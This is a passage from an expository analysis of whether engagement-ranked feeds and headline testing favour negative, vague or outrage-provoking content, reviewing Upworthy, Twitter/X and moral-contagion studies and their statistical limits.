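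Suppose a story has four candidate headlines, drawn from a population whose true click rates average 139 per 10,000 with a standard deviation of 20 (an invented figure). The best of four is on average about one standard deviation above the mean, so a system that always picked the headline with the highest true rate would get about 160 clicks per 10,000. That is a gain of 21 clicks, compared with 3 from the average negative word. The gain would be larger with more candidates, and Upworthy's editors commonly had to propose 25 headlines before choosing which ones to test.

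A system can only estimate the true rates, though. Upworthy showed each package about 3,570 times on average. At a rate of 1.39%, a package would get about 50 clicks, with a standard deviation of about 7 from chance alone. Per 10,000 showings, that standard deviation is about 20 clicks, which is as large as the spread of true rates in the example and six times the effect of a negative word. A single test of this size therefore can't show whether one negative word helped. Robertson and colleagues could detect the effect only because they pooled thousands of tests.

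Chance also makes winners look better than they are, because a headline that comes first has usually been both good and lucky. In the example, the measured rates vary more than the true ones, and the leader's measured rate is on average about 168 clicks per 10,000. Half of its lead over the average is luck, so its true rate is about 154, which is what the editors should expect if they repeat the test. Choosing the leader still gains about 15 clicks, nearly five times as many as a negative word.

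Stopping rules can add to this error. An editor who tends to stop a test when one headline is far ahead will often stop during a lucky run. *The Washington Post* has used software that, according to *Reading dies in complexity* (Shulman, Markowitz and Rogers, 2024), shows the better-performing headlines more often and declares a winner at 95% confidence. If there is no clear winner after 20 minutes, the newspaper takes the headline with the highest click rate, so the choice may rest largely on luck.

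A headline can win clicks without being sensational. Across 7,371 tests at *The Washington Post*, Shulman and colleagues found that simpler headlines, with more common words and more readable sentences, got slightly more clicks. They found the same relationship at Upworthy, though it was even weaker. So a system that maximises clicks may also favour clear writing.

### How much a headline should leave out

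Clickbait relies on withheld information as well as negative words. Aubin Le Quéré and Matias list nine earlier, contradictory experimental findings on whether headlines that withhold information to create a "curiosity gap" beat headlines that summarise the story. Two were clearly positive, three were clearly negative, and four showed no clear effect.

Most of these findings come from laboratory studies. Scacco and Muddiman (2019) had 2,057 participants rate headlines on a five-point scale. Question headlines scored 0.03 points lower than summaries, and headlines that pointed ahead to something unnamed ("this is what they got") made no clear difference. Janet, Richards and Landrum (2020) let 900 people choose from a list of articles and found no significant effect of either style. In an experiment by Molina and colleagues (2021) with 150 people, clickbait made participants less likely to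 read the article. But Menon and Soman (2002) found that giving people less information raised their interest. Outside the laboratory, Lai and Farbrot (2014) reported one comparison in which question headlines won more clicks and another with mixed results.

Aubin Le Quéré and Matias suspected that the problem was sorting headlines into just two categories, "curiosity gap" and "summary". If curiosity peaks at a moderate amount of information, making a headline vaguer should help when it reveals too much and hurt when it already reveals too little. To test this, they scored headlines for concreteness using an existing dictionary in which people had rated thousands of words, with "tomato" scoring 5 and "idea" 1.62. They also gave names of people, places and organisations a 5, then averaged the scores of each headline's words. When 176 people rated a sample of 320 headlines, their average ratings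 correlated fairly well with the computed scores (0.61).

The researchers then compared headlines within 8,977 Upworthy experiments, keeping the image constant. The effect of concreteness depended on how concrete the headlines in a test were overall:

| Average concreteness of the headlines in a test | Share of tests | What a more concrete headline did |
|---|---|---|
| Below 2.58 | 8.7% | Won more clicks |
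| 2.58 to 3.06 | About 40% | Made no clear difference |
| Above 3.06 | 50.9% | Won fewer clicks |

In the test with the vaguest headlines, the model predicts 91 clicks per 10,000 showings for a fairly concrete headline and 86 for a fairly vague one. In the test with the most concrete headlines, it predicts more clicks for the vague headline, 117 compared with 106. These differences are larger than the effect of one negative word, but they come from the two extremes of the scale.

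The curve has the shape that information-gap theory predicts. It also suggests that even a system optimizing only for the next click should not make headlines as vague as possible, because a headline that reveals almost nothing gets fewer clicks than one that reveals a little more. Up to that point, though, the system is rewarded for withholding information. A vaguer headline would have been expected to win in half of the tests, and a more concrete one in fewer than one in ten. Aubin Le Quéré and Matias caution that this imbalance may be specific to Upworthy, whose visitors may have liked vague headlines.

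Their explanation for the nine conflicting results is plausible, since an experiment could find either effect depending on where its headlines fell on the curve. To confirm it, somebody would have to score the headlines from those experiments on the same scale. The experiments also measured different things, and people who say they intend to read an article may behave differently from people scrolling past it.

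### A fault in the archive

All of the Upworthy results depend on random assignment, which probably failed for part of the archive. An outside researcher noticed that the packages in some tests had been shown suspiciously unequal numbers of times. Matias, who co-created the archive, reports that his team investigated and found that the imbalance began on June 25, 2013, ended on January 10, 2014, and varied with the time of day a test started.

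The likely cause was a cache, which stores copies of web pages to help a site handle heavy traffic. Upworthy's software chose packages at random, but the cache seems to have stored a page with one package and shown it to everybody until the copy expired, then fetched a page with another. Visitors at different times would then have seen different headlines. If a celebrity's fans arrived in the first hour and the general public in the second, a difference in clicks could come from the audiences rather than the headlines. Former engineers suggested this explanation but could not point to a particular change in the code, so it is well supported but unconfirmed.

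Matias, Munger and colleagues published a correction in December 2024. They estimated that the fault affected up to 7,004 tests, or 22% of the archive, and advised researchers to leave these out of causal studies. The archive team had also alerted the seven groups that had published causal research with the data. According to Matias, the groups repeated their analyses without the doubtful tests and no finding changed materially. Robertson and colleagues got nearly identical results, and Gligorić and colleagues found no differences. This fits a fault unrelated to the wording of the headlines, which would add noise without consistently favouring negative words. Aubin Le Quéré and Matias had probably excluded the doubtful tests already, since they started from 17,867 tests, about as many as remain of the 22,743 after removing 22%.

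### What the clicks leave out

The archive records what people clicked, not how they felt. Robertson and colleagues state that their results do not show that readers felt worse when they read negative headlines. Nobody measured the curiosity of Upworthy's visitors either. Information-gap theory is a good explanation for the curve in the click data, but a vague headline might also win because it is easier to read or appeals to more people.

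The click counts also don't record what happened after the click. Loewenstein observed that satisfied curiosity tends to disappoint, so some visitors may have regretted clicking, but the archive can't show how many.

Robertson and colleagues found that stories published later in the period got markedly fewer clicks, and they suggest that Upworthy's style worked best while it was new. This would fit the earlier example of a reader who trusts an app less after falling for bait. But it is only a hint, because Upworthy did not assign stories to dates at random and its audience may have changed over those two years. The archive contains only totals for each package, so researchers cannot tell whether people who clicked on bait came back less often.

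## Do anger and moral outrage draw more reactions?

Angry words made no detectable difference to clicks at Upworthy, but Robertson and colleagues suggested that anger may matter more for shares and replies. Most research on the question covers political posts on Twitter and Facebook. Much of it concerns *moral outrage*, anger at somebody for breaking a moral rule.

### Moral-emotional words

In *Emotion shapes the diffusion of moralized content in social networks*, Brady, Wills and colleagues (2017) analysed 563,312 tweets about gun control, same-sex marriage and climate change. They used a dictionary of moral words and a dictionary of emotional words, and called the 159 words found in both "moral-emotional". "Hate" is in both, while "duty" is only in the moral dictionary and "fear" only in the emotional one. They counted the moral-emotional words in each tweet and tested whether tweets with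 more of them were retweeted more, adjusting for the author's follower count and verified status and for any links, photos or videos.

Each additional moral-emotional word was associated with 19% more retweets in tweets about gun control, 17% more in those about same-sex marriage and 24% more in those about climate change, or about 20% on average. The increases multiply, so a tweet that would otherwise get 10 retweets would be expected to get 12 with one such word and 14.4 with two. Purely moral words made little difference. Purely emotional words were associated with smaller increases, and only on two of the three topics.

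The list includes positive words, so this is not quite a finding about anger. In the tweets about same-sex marriage, which were mostly celebratory, each positive moral-emotional word was associated with 92% more retweets and each negative one with 13% fewer. For climate change, only the negative words were associated with more retweets. When the researchers looked at separate emotions, anger was associated with more sharing of climate tweets but less sharing of tweets about same-sex marriage. Few readers would see outrage in one of their sample tweets, which calls for a fair climate deal and describes fighting climate change as fighting hunger.

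### The letters X, Y and Z

Burton, Cruz and Hahn (2021), in *Reconsidering Evidence of Moral Contagion in Online Social Networks*, reproduced these results from the original data and applied the method to six other collections of tweets. For comparison, they tested a deliberately absurd theory, that the letters X, Y and Z make tweets spread. The table gives the change in sharing before they adjusted for how many followers the tweet's author had and similar factors.

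| Subject of the tweets | Number of tweets | Change per moral-emotional word | Change per X, Y or Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 | 172,697 | +15% | +8% |
| #MeToo | 151,035 | −9% | +13% |
| Mueller report | 39,068 | +28% | +12% |
| 2016 US election | 8,233 | No clear change | +1% |
| Brexit result | 5,660 | No clear change | No clear change |
| Women's March | 3,778 | No clear change | −11% |

Moral-emotional words went with more sharing in only two of the six collections, and the COVID-19 result disappeared when the researchers made the same adjustments as the 2017 study. The letters went with more sharing in four collections. In five, counting the letters predicted sharing better than counting moral-emotional words alone.

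Burton and colleagues used the correlation between the letter X and retweets to show that very large collections of tweets contain accidental patterns, so even a highly significant correlation is weak evidence of a cause. Longer tweets contain more of every letter, which may partly explain this correlation. They also showed that the result for moral-emotional words can change with reasonable choices about what to adjust for and whether to leave out the most-shared tweets, though they accept that the effect may well exist.

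Some of the failures in the table are weaker evidence than they look. For the Women's March, the margin of error runs from 23% fewer shares per word to 38% more, so a 20% effect could easily have gone undetected. The election collection contained only tweets with more than 1,000 retweets, so it had no unsuccessful tweets for comparison. The #MeToo result is harder to dismiss, because that collection is large and the effect is the opposite of the one predicted.

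Brady, Rathje and colleagues (2025) responded in *Estimating the effect size of moral contagion in online networks* with a preregistered replication on 849,266 posts, in which each moral-emotional word went with 15% more sharing. The five new topics included the death of George Floyd and the dispute over masks, according to Hendrix (2021) in *Psychologists observe moral contagion on Facebook & Twitter*. Brady's team also pooled 27 studies from five laboratories, covering 4.8 million posts. One version of their abstract gives the average increase per word as 12%. The published version, quoted in FORRT's *Emotion shapes the diffusion of moralized content in social networks*, gives 13%, with a margin of error from 6% to 20%.

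The best current estimate is therefore about 13% per word, and the original 20% is at the upper end of the plausible range. Some of the same researchers produced both figures, but a summary that Van Bavel (2025) shared online reports an effect of 17% in the larger, preregistered studies. If unpublished failures or flexible analysis had greatly inflated the average, those studies should have found a smaller effect than the rest.

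The effect varies a lot around the average, depending on how people frame an issue and how researchers measure moral content. On Chinese social media, *The Impact of Blame Attribution on Moral Contagion in Controversial Events* found that moral-emotional language spread widely when people framed an issue around individuals, but that the effect weakened or reversed for questions of governance. In *Revisiting Moral Contagion Theory in Social Media Data*, Cheng, Rice and colleagues (2025) used a language model instead of word lists on nine of the older datasets. Moral content was associated with more sharing in seven of them, including #MeToo, and the effects were often much larger than those found with word lists. This work in progress supports the general idea, but it measures moral content of any kind, emotional or not.

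### Opponents and bad news

Mentioning political opponents goes with a much bigger increase in sharing than moral-emotional language does. Rathje, Van Bavel and van der Linden (2021), in *Out-group animosity drives engagement on social media*, studied 2,730,215 Facebook posts and tweets by American news outlets and members of Congress. They counted words for the author's own political side (the in-group) and for the other side (the out-group), including party labels and politicians' names. These were the average changes in sharing for each additional word:

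| Type of word | Change in shares per word |
|---|---|
| Out-group | +67% |
| Negative emotion | +14% |
| Moral-emotional | +10% |
| In-group | No clear change |
| Positive emotion | −5% |

The out-group effect was 99% for members of Congress and 41% for news outlets. Each out-group word was also associated with more than twice as many "angry" reactions on Facebook.

However, a post can use an out-group word without attacking the out-group. One of the most shared posts from a liberal outlet announced that President Trump had been impeached, which would have been major news in any wording. A popular Republican tweet asked readers to retweet it as a message to two leading Democrats. Both posts count as out-group language, so the 67% includes the effects of major news and direct requests as well as hostility.

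Watson, van der Linden and colleagues (2024), in *Negative online news articles are shared more to social media*, examined how often ordinary users posted links to news stories. They counted about 579 million Facebook posts and tweets linking to 95,282 articles from the *Daily Mail*, *Guardian*, *New York Times* and *New York Post*. They classed an article as negative if its emotional words had a negative average score in a standard dictionary. Negative articles got 1.91 times as many posts as the others. The increase was 98% on Facebook and 34% on Twitter, though the researchers collected the two sets of counts differently.

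This increase is not comparable with the much smaller 2.3% gain in clicks from one negative word in an Upworthy headline, because Watson and colleagues classified whole articles about different events. The increase remained after they adjusted for topic, although negative sports articles did not consistently do better. In most of their datasets, negativity mattered more when an article was mainly about the out-group. Earlier studies had disagreed about negativity. In a study of Dutch news that Watson and colleagues cite, positive tone predicted sharing better than negative tone did.

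### Is it the wording?

Unlike the Upworthy tests, the studies of sharing compare posts written by different people, about different events, for different followers. Any of these differences could produce the pattern.

Suppose a campaigner and a town clerk each write 100 posts. Whatever the wording, the campaigner's eager followers share each of her posts 50 times, and the clerk's followers share each of his 10 times. The campaigner uses moral-emotional words in 80 of her posts, and the clerk uses them in 20 of his. Posts with such words average (80 × 50 + 20 × 10) ÷ 100 = 42 shares, more than twice the average of 18 for the rest, even though the wording has no effect.

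Adjusting for the number of followers would not solve this problem if both authors have 5,000 followers but the campaigner's followers are keener. Topic is just as hard to adjust for, because a tweet about a deadly flood and a tweet about a committee meeting can both be "about climate change". Watson and colleagues adjusted for the characteristics of articles by modelling both how often people share an article and how likely it is to be negative. The method works if either model is right, but neither model includes the importance of the event. Pooling more studies of this kind would make the estimate of the correlation more precise, but the correlation could still reflect differences in topic and audience.

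Experiments can isolate the effect of wording. In five preregistered experiments with 2,498 people, Brady and Van Bavel (2025), in *Social identity shapes antecedents and functional outcomes of moral emotion expression*, found that including moral-emotional expressions in political messages made people more willing to share them. Participants reported only what they intended to do, so the experiments show that wording can matter but not how much of the 13% it explains. People also saw partisans who shared such messages as more committed to their own side, though less open-minded and, for people on the other side, less worth talking to. People may therefore share outraged posts partly to show their friends where they stand.

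A recommender's model can use any pattern that predicts reactions, even the letter X, whether or not the pattern causes them. Burton and colleagues' criticism is therefore a serious problem for a theory of human psychology but a smaller one for the claim that a system trained on reactions would favour charged posts. That claim only requires the correlation to hold in new posts, and on average it has.

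### Angry words and angry readers

The word counts measure the emotion an author expresses, but the argument about momentary states concerns the emotion a post arouses in the reader. These can differ. For example, an angry post can make its readers feel understood. Rathje and colleagues found that emotional words were only weakly related to which reaction buttons people pressed on Facebook, and concluded that such words may be an imprecise measure of what a post makes people feel.

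Qi, Ito and colleagues (2026), in *From Detection to Characterization*, tried to detect the emotion that Japanese posts on X arouse in readers. They asked a language model whether each post seemed intended to anger or provoke readers and whether it was likely to succeed. They then used 18,558 labelled posts to train a classifier to find ragebait. One example of ragebait, which contains no angry words, was the remark that people who call themselves neither left-wing nor right-wing are almost always right-wing. Neither a complaint that a politician's punishment was far too lenient nor a grumpy review of an electric cooker counted as ragebait.

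The classifier labelled 6.42% of 17.4 million posts as ragebait. In a related set of posts, a second program detected anger in 26.6% of replies to ragebait and 4.3% of replies to other posts. Relative to the author's follower count, ragebait got likes at about the same rate as other posts, reposts at a slightly higher rate, and replies and quotes at a clearly higher rate. Under X's August 2026 weights, a reply or quote counts ten times as much as a like.

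These figures depend on a difficult judgement. Two people who labelled a sample of 200 posts agreed 78.5% of the time, compared with about 50% if they had labelled at random. The classifier probably also flags many posts wrongly. The language model had labelled 4.1% of a random sample of popular posts as ragebait. If that rate held for all 17.4 million posts, and the classifier caught 86% of ragebait as it did in testing, it would have flagged about 3.5% of posts correctly and the other 2.9% by mistake. This is a rough estimate because the two samples differ.

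Topic could confound this comparison too. Party politics, vaccines, discrimination and personal conflict made up 52% of ragebait content and 15% of the content of other posts. Qi and colleagues did not compare replies within each topic, and even a careful post about vaccines may get angry replies. Anger in a reply also doesn't show who the target is, since someone who replies angrily to a post about an injustice may be agreeing with its author.

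### Outrage at real wrongs

People often have good reason to be outraged. If a nurse reveals that her hospital hid its infection figures, readers who respond angrily have understood what she told them, and their shares may force the hospital to answer. They might well stand by those shares a year later. Brady, Crockett and Van Bavel write in *The MAD Model of Moral Contagion* that the same process that spreads moralised content also helps people organise revolutions and draw attention to social problems. Hendrix makes a similar point about George Floyd's death, which people understandably described in moral and emotional terms. Negative news can also be useful, and Watson and colleagues cite research in which it led people to look for more information.

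People can also reply thoughtfully to a provocative post. A librarian who sees the taunt about library users may patiently explain how the town pays for its library because she doesn't want other readers to believe a falsehood. She isn't lashing out or asking for more posts like it.

Sincere outrage can still do harm, though. *Morally Motivated Networked Harassment as Normative Reinforcement* (Marwick, 2021) draws on interviews with 28 people who had been harassed and 9 platform workers to describe how groups use moral outrage to justify harassing someone they think has broken a rule. The University of Giessen's *Moralized language predicts hate speech on social media* summarises research that found more hate speech in replies to posts with moralised language in three Twitter datasets. This is again a correlation, and some of the hate may come from people who object to a justified complaint.

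A one-step objective can't distinguish these cases because it records only the reaction, not the reason for it. The librarian's correction goes into the training data as one more reply to a taunt, so the model may predict more replies to the next taunt. A post with an infuriating mistake can therefore rank higher because people correct it.

Negative weights on actions such as "not interested" help a little, since readers may dismiss the taunt more often than the nurse's post. But a reader who enjoys a fight will not dismiss it. A designer could also reduce the weight on replies, but that would push the nurse's post down along with the taunt. A ragebait classifier would have to infer the author's intentions from the text, but a malicious stranger could make the nurse's accusation in the same words, and the text doesn't establish whether the hospital really hid its figures.

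Scoring each post by how a calm reader would respond, as in the path-specific method, would remove the taunt's advantage. It would also remove much of the advantage of the nurse's post, because her readers reply and share partly out of anger. To treat the two posts differently, the system would need information on whether the accusation is true or whether readers were later glad to have seen it, and the immediate response provides neither.

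## Do engagement-ranked feeds show people more of what provokes them?

Even if people share charged posts more on average, a feed may not show them more such posts, because the ranking also depends on many other predicted reactions. Researchers outside the company can check whether it does with an *audit*, in which they record the posts a feed shows a person and compare them with the posts she would have seen under a different ranking rule, the *baseline*.

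### Choosing a baseline

The usual baseline for an engagement-ranked feed is a reverse-chronological one, which shows the newest posts from the accounts a person follows. Someone who follows angry campaigners will see angry posts in both feeds, so comparing the two removes much of the effect of whom she follows. Without a baseline, an auditor who found that four in ten posts were angry couldn't tell whether this was due to the ranking or to the accounts the reader had chosen.

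Chronological order also favours some posts over others, because accounts that post often take up more of the feed. Suppose a reader follows a news agency that posts 41 calm items a day and nine friends who post once a day each, three of them angrily. Only 3 of the 50 posts, or 6%, are angry. A feed that showed one post from each account would be 30% angry, even though its rule doesn't depend on anger. X ranks repeated posts by the same author lower, which pushes its feed in this direction.

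The two feeds also draw on different posts, because X's ranked feed includes accounts the user doesn't follow and the chronological feed does not. A difference between the feeds may therefore come from including those accounts rather than from how the system orders posts.

A reader may also like the livelier posts from the accounts she follows. Following an account doesn't let her choose only those posts, so a ranking that picked them out would help her. To rule this out, an auditor has to ask her whether she prefers them.

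### What Twitter's ranking selected in 2023

For *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) recruited 806 American Twitter users through an online work platform in February 2023, before Twitter became X. Each participant installed a browser extension that covered the screen and copied the first ten tweets from their ranked feed before they could read them. At the same time, the researchers fetched the ten newest tweets from the accounts the participant followed.

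Participants then answered questions about all of these tweets, in random order. For each tweet, they judged which emotions the author expressed, reported what they felt themselves, and said whether they wanted to see tweets like it on Twitter. If the tweet was political, they also judged its leaning and how hostile it was towards the other political side (the out-group), and reported how it made them feel about each side.

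The table gives the main differences between the ranked and chronological feeds, measured in standard deviations of the chronological tweets. For example, +0.47 means the average was higher in the ranked feed by a little under half the typical spread.

| Measure | Ranked feed compared with chronological |
|---|---|
| Authors' anger, all tweets | +0.47 |
| Authors' anger, political tweets | +0.75 |
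| Readers' anger, all tweets | +0.27 |
| Readers' anger, political tweets | +0.37 |
| Readers' happiness, all tweets | +0.12 |
| Partisanship | +0.24 |
| Hostility towards the out-group | +0.24 |
| Readers' feelings about their out-group | −0.17 |
| Readers' feelings about their own side | +0.08 |
| Wanting to see such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Wanting to see such tweets, political tweets | −0.18 |

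The ranking increased the anger readers perceived in tweet authors about twice as much as it increased perceived sadness (+0.22) or anxiety (+0.23). Readers might have misjudged these emotions, so the researchers asked the language model GPT-4 the same questions about the tweets, and its answers showed a similar pattern. Bouchaud and colleagues, who audited Twitter at about the same time, also found more emotional posts in the ranked feed than in the chronological one.

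The ranked feed left readers happier, but also angrier, sadder and more anxious. The researchers had registered a prediction that it would make people happier and reduce the other three emotions, since companies test whether their rankings bring users back. The ranking therefore seems to favour posts that stir emotion in general, and especially anger when the subject is politics.

The last two rows bear most directly on whether the ranking exploits people. Readers wanted the ranked tweets very slightly more overall but wanted the political ones less, so the ranking presumably did better with other subjects. Twitter's internal tests had found that people spent more time on the site with the ranked feed, even though it showed them political tweets they were less keen to see. One would expect this if those tweets worked by setting off a momentary state.

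It isn't proof, though. The time spent on the site covers the whole feed, and much of it may have gone to posts such as dog pictures. The survey also asked for a judgement right after each tweet, which is more considered than a click but doesn't show what someone wants over several months. Some participants may have given answers they thought made them look good.

The participants were younger than Twitter users generally (53% were under 35, compared with 33% in a national survey) and more often Democrats (56% compared with 43%). The researchers looked at only the first ten tweets of each feed, while Bouchaud and colleagues found that people viewed about 30 in a session. Using the first five tweets instead of ten gave similar results.

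### A feed built from what people said they wanted

Milli and colleagues used the same answers to build a third feed. They gave each of a participant's roughly 20 tweets a score of 1 if she wanted to see such tweets, 0 if she was indifferent and −1 if she did not want to see them. They then kept the ten highest-scoring tweets, breaking ties at random. Compared with Twitter's ranking, this feed contained less anger, sadness and anxiety, was less partisan and less hostile, and left readers happier.

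The drop in partisanship came almost entirely from removing tweets by the reader's political opponents. Readers saw less hostility towards their own side and about as much towards the other side. The researchers found no significant difference between this feed and Twitter's in how the tweets made readers feel about either side.

A variant of the ranking broke ties in favour of tweets without out-group hostility instead of at random. This made the feed much less hostile and did not show readers more content from their own side. That side effect may therefore depend on details of the design. It may also depend on the small pool of tweets, half of which Twitter's ranking had already picked. The pool may not have included civil posts from opponents that readers would have welcomed.

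The researchers made no advance predictions about this feed, and part of its success follows from how it was constructed. A participant who has just reported that a tweet made her angry is likely to say next that she doesn't want more like it, so sorting by the second answer will also reduce the anger reported in the first. A stronger test would use people's earlier answers to choose new tweets, then measure how they felt about those.

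### Posts that conflict with the reader's values

A post can also provoke people by expressing values they don't share. For *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (2026), Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues collected the feeds of 715 American X users in September and October 2024, with quotas for ethnicity, gender and party. They used the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's list of 19 basic values, such as tradition, caring and the preservation of nature. Participants stated how much each value mattered to them, and a language model trained on human judgements labelled the values that posts expressed.

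The researchers looked only at posts from accounts each person followed, so posts from strangers could not explain the result. They examined which of these posts the "For You" feed was more likely to promote. The feed amplified posts that expressed conformity to rules, security in society and tradition, and demoted posts about caring, dependability and nature.

To compare this with what people valued, Epstein and colleagues used Spearman's rank correlation, which measures how far two orderings agree. With no ties, the formula is

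ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Here n is the number of values and d is the difference between a value's two ranks. Suppose a reader ranks four values in the order caring, nature, security, tradition, and the feed amplifies them in the order security, tradition, nature, caring. The differences are 3, 1, 2 and 2, their squares add up to 18, and ρ is 1 − 108/60 = −0.8. ρ ranges from −1 for opposite orders to 1 for identical ones.

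People followed accounts that matched their own values moderately well, with an average correlation of 0.302 and no difference between the parties. The feed tended to amplify the values in these accounts' posts that the reader ranked lower, with an average correlation of −0.150. The table gives the results by party.

| Compared with the person's own values | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
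| Values the feed amplified | −0.229 | −0.041 |
| Values people thought it amplified | 0.031 | 0.162 |
| Values in posts they liked | 0.254 | 0.222 |
| Values in posts they reposted | 0.408 | 0.284 |
| Values in posts they replied to | −0.070 | 0.056 |

A preregistered replication gave −0.199 for Democrats and 0.037 for Republicans. The mismatch is therefore fairly well supported for Democrats, but for Republicans it is close to zero and changes sign between the two samples.

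Press reports claimed more than the study supports. Engadget's *Study finds X algorithm prioritizes ragebait that disproportionately impacts Democrats* reported that participants soon began to see things that angered them, but Epstein and colleagues did not measure anger. A post praising tradition can rank high in the feed of someone who cares little for it without annoying her. Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026), a news article from the university where the researchers did much of the work, reported that users engage more with content they disagree with. In the table, likes and reposts in both parties lean toward content users agree with, and only Democrats' replies lean toward content they disagree with.

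### How a rare reaction can shape the feed

Epstein and colleagues suspect that replies explain the mismatch. People like and repost what they agree with, but they sometimes reply to argue. If the system gives replies enough weight, it will learn to show people more of what they argue with. Replies made up only 6.8% of the likes, reposts and replies in the study, so the weight would have to be large to explain the mismatch.

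The researchers point to code that Twitter published in 2023, in which a predicted reply counted up to 27 times as much as a predicted like. According to *Engagement Weight Calculator*, an online tool based on that code, the weights were 13.5 for a reply and 0.5 for a like. Suppose that 7 of every 100 reactions are replies and 93 are likes, and that the model predicts them at those rates. Replies would add 7 × 13.5 = 94.5 to the total and likes 93 × 0.5 = 46.5, so replies would supply two thirds of it. With X's August 2026 weights of 5 and 0.5, they would supply 43%. A rare reaction can therefore make up a large share of the total, although this example leaves out all other reactions, and a reaction affects the order of posts only if its predicted chance differs between them.

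Nobody outside X knows which weights were in force in autumn 2024. Even the 2023 figures changed. In the first days after the release, NYU CSMaP reported that a reply was worth 27 *retweets*, or 54 likes. The Knight First Amendment Institute noted that Twitter had already edited the file once, which probably explains the difference.

The direct evidence on replies is thin. The researchers tracked participants' reactions for 24 hours and obtained 961 reactions with labelled values from 149 people. If 6.8% of these were replies, the result for replies rests on about 65 replies, divided between two parties. Epstein and colleagues say the mechanism still needs causal testing and more data, and Epstein stressed to 404 Media, in *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026), that the study was observational.

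The gap between the parties could also arise without quarrelsome replies. Conservatives tend to rank tradition, conformity and security higher than liberals do. If X's feed promoted posts expressing these values to everybody, perhaps because such posts are popular on the site, it would suit Republicans better than Democrats. Epstein and colleagues found that the posts with the most likes, reposts and replies overall fitted Republicans' values better. A researcher could separate the two explanations by changing the weight the feed gives to replies for a random group of users and seeing whether the mismatch shrinks.

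### X's answer

X has in effect tried something similar, though it hasn't published an experiment. Nikita Bier, the company's former head of product, responded to the study in August 2026 in a post quoted by 404 Media. He wrote that the part of the system that predicts replies had been the largest source of ragebait, and that X knew angry replies were leading people to see more of it. He said the company had therefore given the reply predictor a "15x boost" for friends' posts in July, and that ragebait had fallen by an order of magnitude.

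This is stronger evidence for the researchers' explanation than their own 65 or so replies, because it comes from someone with access to X's internal data and little reason to invent the fault. The claimed improvement is harder to assess because Bier did not say how X defined or counted ragebait, and the company had an interest in calling the problem solved.

X had also given a different reason for what appears to be the same change. On July 13, Bier said the system lacked data on who follows whom, as Engadget reported in *X's algorithm will finally prioritize replies from people you already follow* (2026). As a result, friends appeared less often in people's replies, and the reply section felt like a "battleground" with strangers. This complaint is related to ragebait in the feed but distinct from it.

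*A Like Is Worth 0.5* explains that, in the code X released in August, the boost adds 15 to the usual reply weight of 5. The new weight is therefore 20, four times the old one. The boost applies only to original posts, not replies or reposts, and only if the reader and the author follow each other.

A stranger's taunt might have a 5% chance of a reply and a friend's holiday photo a 2% chance (both figures are invented). On the reply term alone, the taunt scores 0.05 × 5 × 0.75 = 0.19, since X multiplies strangers' scores by 0.75. Before the change, the photo scored 0.02 × 5 = 0.10 and ranked below the taunt. Now it scores 0.02 × 20 = 0.40 and ranks above it.

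The taunt still gets the same score, so the change works by moving friends' posts ahead of it. It will do less for a reader who has few friends on the site or whose friends rarely post. It also rewards friends for posting infuriating things. A friend's political jab with a 5% chance of a reply now gets 1.00, well ahead of the holiday photo.

One user's count fits the first part of this account. In *Twitter Thoughts For You*, the blogger thezvi found that followed accounts supplied 37% of the first 300 items in the feed after the change, up from 27% before. The count covers only one feed and doesn't measure how many of the other items were ragebait.

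Bier also wrote that the system no longer favoured replies. The published weights make this hard to judge. A reply still has ten times the weight of a like, but the weights reflect both how much X values an action and how rare it is, according to *X published the real rules of reach* (Foreground Digital, 2026). Readers of the code cannot separate the two. They also cannot tell from the weights which posts the model predicts people will reply to, because that depends on the reactions in its training data. Two feeds with identical weights could differ greatly if people mostly replied to friends on one and to enemies on the other.

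### Follows, supply and retraining

Ranking influences which accounts people follow, though both audits treat those accounts as the user's own choice. People tend to follow accounts they first saw in their feeds, as Milli and colleagues acknowledge. Gauthier and colleagues (2026) tested this by randomly assigning X users to the ranked or the chronological feed. According to Nature Asia, those who got the ranked feed became more likely to follow conservative activists. Moving users from the ranked feed to the chronological one had little effect on whom they followed, so the chronological baseline partly reflects earlier ranking.

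Authors also write more of whatever does well in the ranked feed, and these posts appear in the chronological feed too. Suppose an audit finds that four in ten posts are angry in the ranked feed and two in ten in the chronological one. A year later, after readers have followed new accounts and authors have learned what spreads, the ranked feed has five in ten and the chronological feed has four. The gap has halved, so an auditor might conclude that the ranking had become milder, even if it had caused the whole increase in both feeds.

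X retrains its model on readers' past responses, which depended on what the feed showed them. Epstein and colleagues describe a possible runaway loop in which a reader argues with a post, sees more posts like it and argues more.

Retraining alone would not keep increasing the number of taunts a reader sees. Suppose she replies to 5% of them and the model's initial estimate is 2%. As she replies, retraining raises the estimate, and the feed shows her more taunts. If the number rises from 20 a week to 60, her replies rise from one a week to three, but she still replies to 5%. Once the estimate reaches 5%, retraining no longer pushes taunts higher in her feed. For the number to keep rising, either the extra taunts must make her more combative, raising her reply rate, or the model must treat her larger number of replies as a sign of a stronger taste for arguments.

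A one-step system may make a user more combative even though it isn't rewarded for doing so, and the next version of the model will then exploit the change. A single-day audit can't show whether the user was already combative or the system helped make her so. Following the same people for months would help, and experiments that alter some users' feeds can isolate the ranking's effect on those users. But these users still read posts by authors who are writing for everyone else's unaltered feeds.

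## Does a feed lose engagement when provocative content is removed?

If provocative posts increase engagement, removing them from a feed should reduce it. Researchers can test this without a platform's help by using a browser extension to alter the feeds of randomly chosen volunteers.

### Hiding toxic posts

For *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media* (2025), Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues recruited 742 people in July 2022, mostly through Twitter advertisements, to use a browser extension. The extension recorded everyone's normal activity for two weeks. For the next six weeks, it hid toxic posts, comments and replies on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube from about half of the participants. "Toxic" here means rude, disrespectful or unreasonable enough that it might make someone leave a discussion. A program estimated what share of people would call each text toxic,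 and the extension hid anything above 30%. The posts below moved up to fill the gap.

The extension hid 6.6% of the material the platforms sent. The table shows the effect on daily activity, relative to the average. "Borderline" means chance alone would produce a change this large 5% to 10% of the time.

| Daily activity | Facebook | Twitter | YouTube |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active time | −9% | No clear change | −7% |
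| Separate visits | No clear change | −24% | −22% |
| Posts and comments loaded | −23% | No clear change | No clear change |
| Ads loaded | −27% | −6% (borderline) | Not measured |
| Comment sections opened | −24% | −13% | Not measured |
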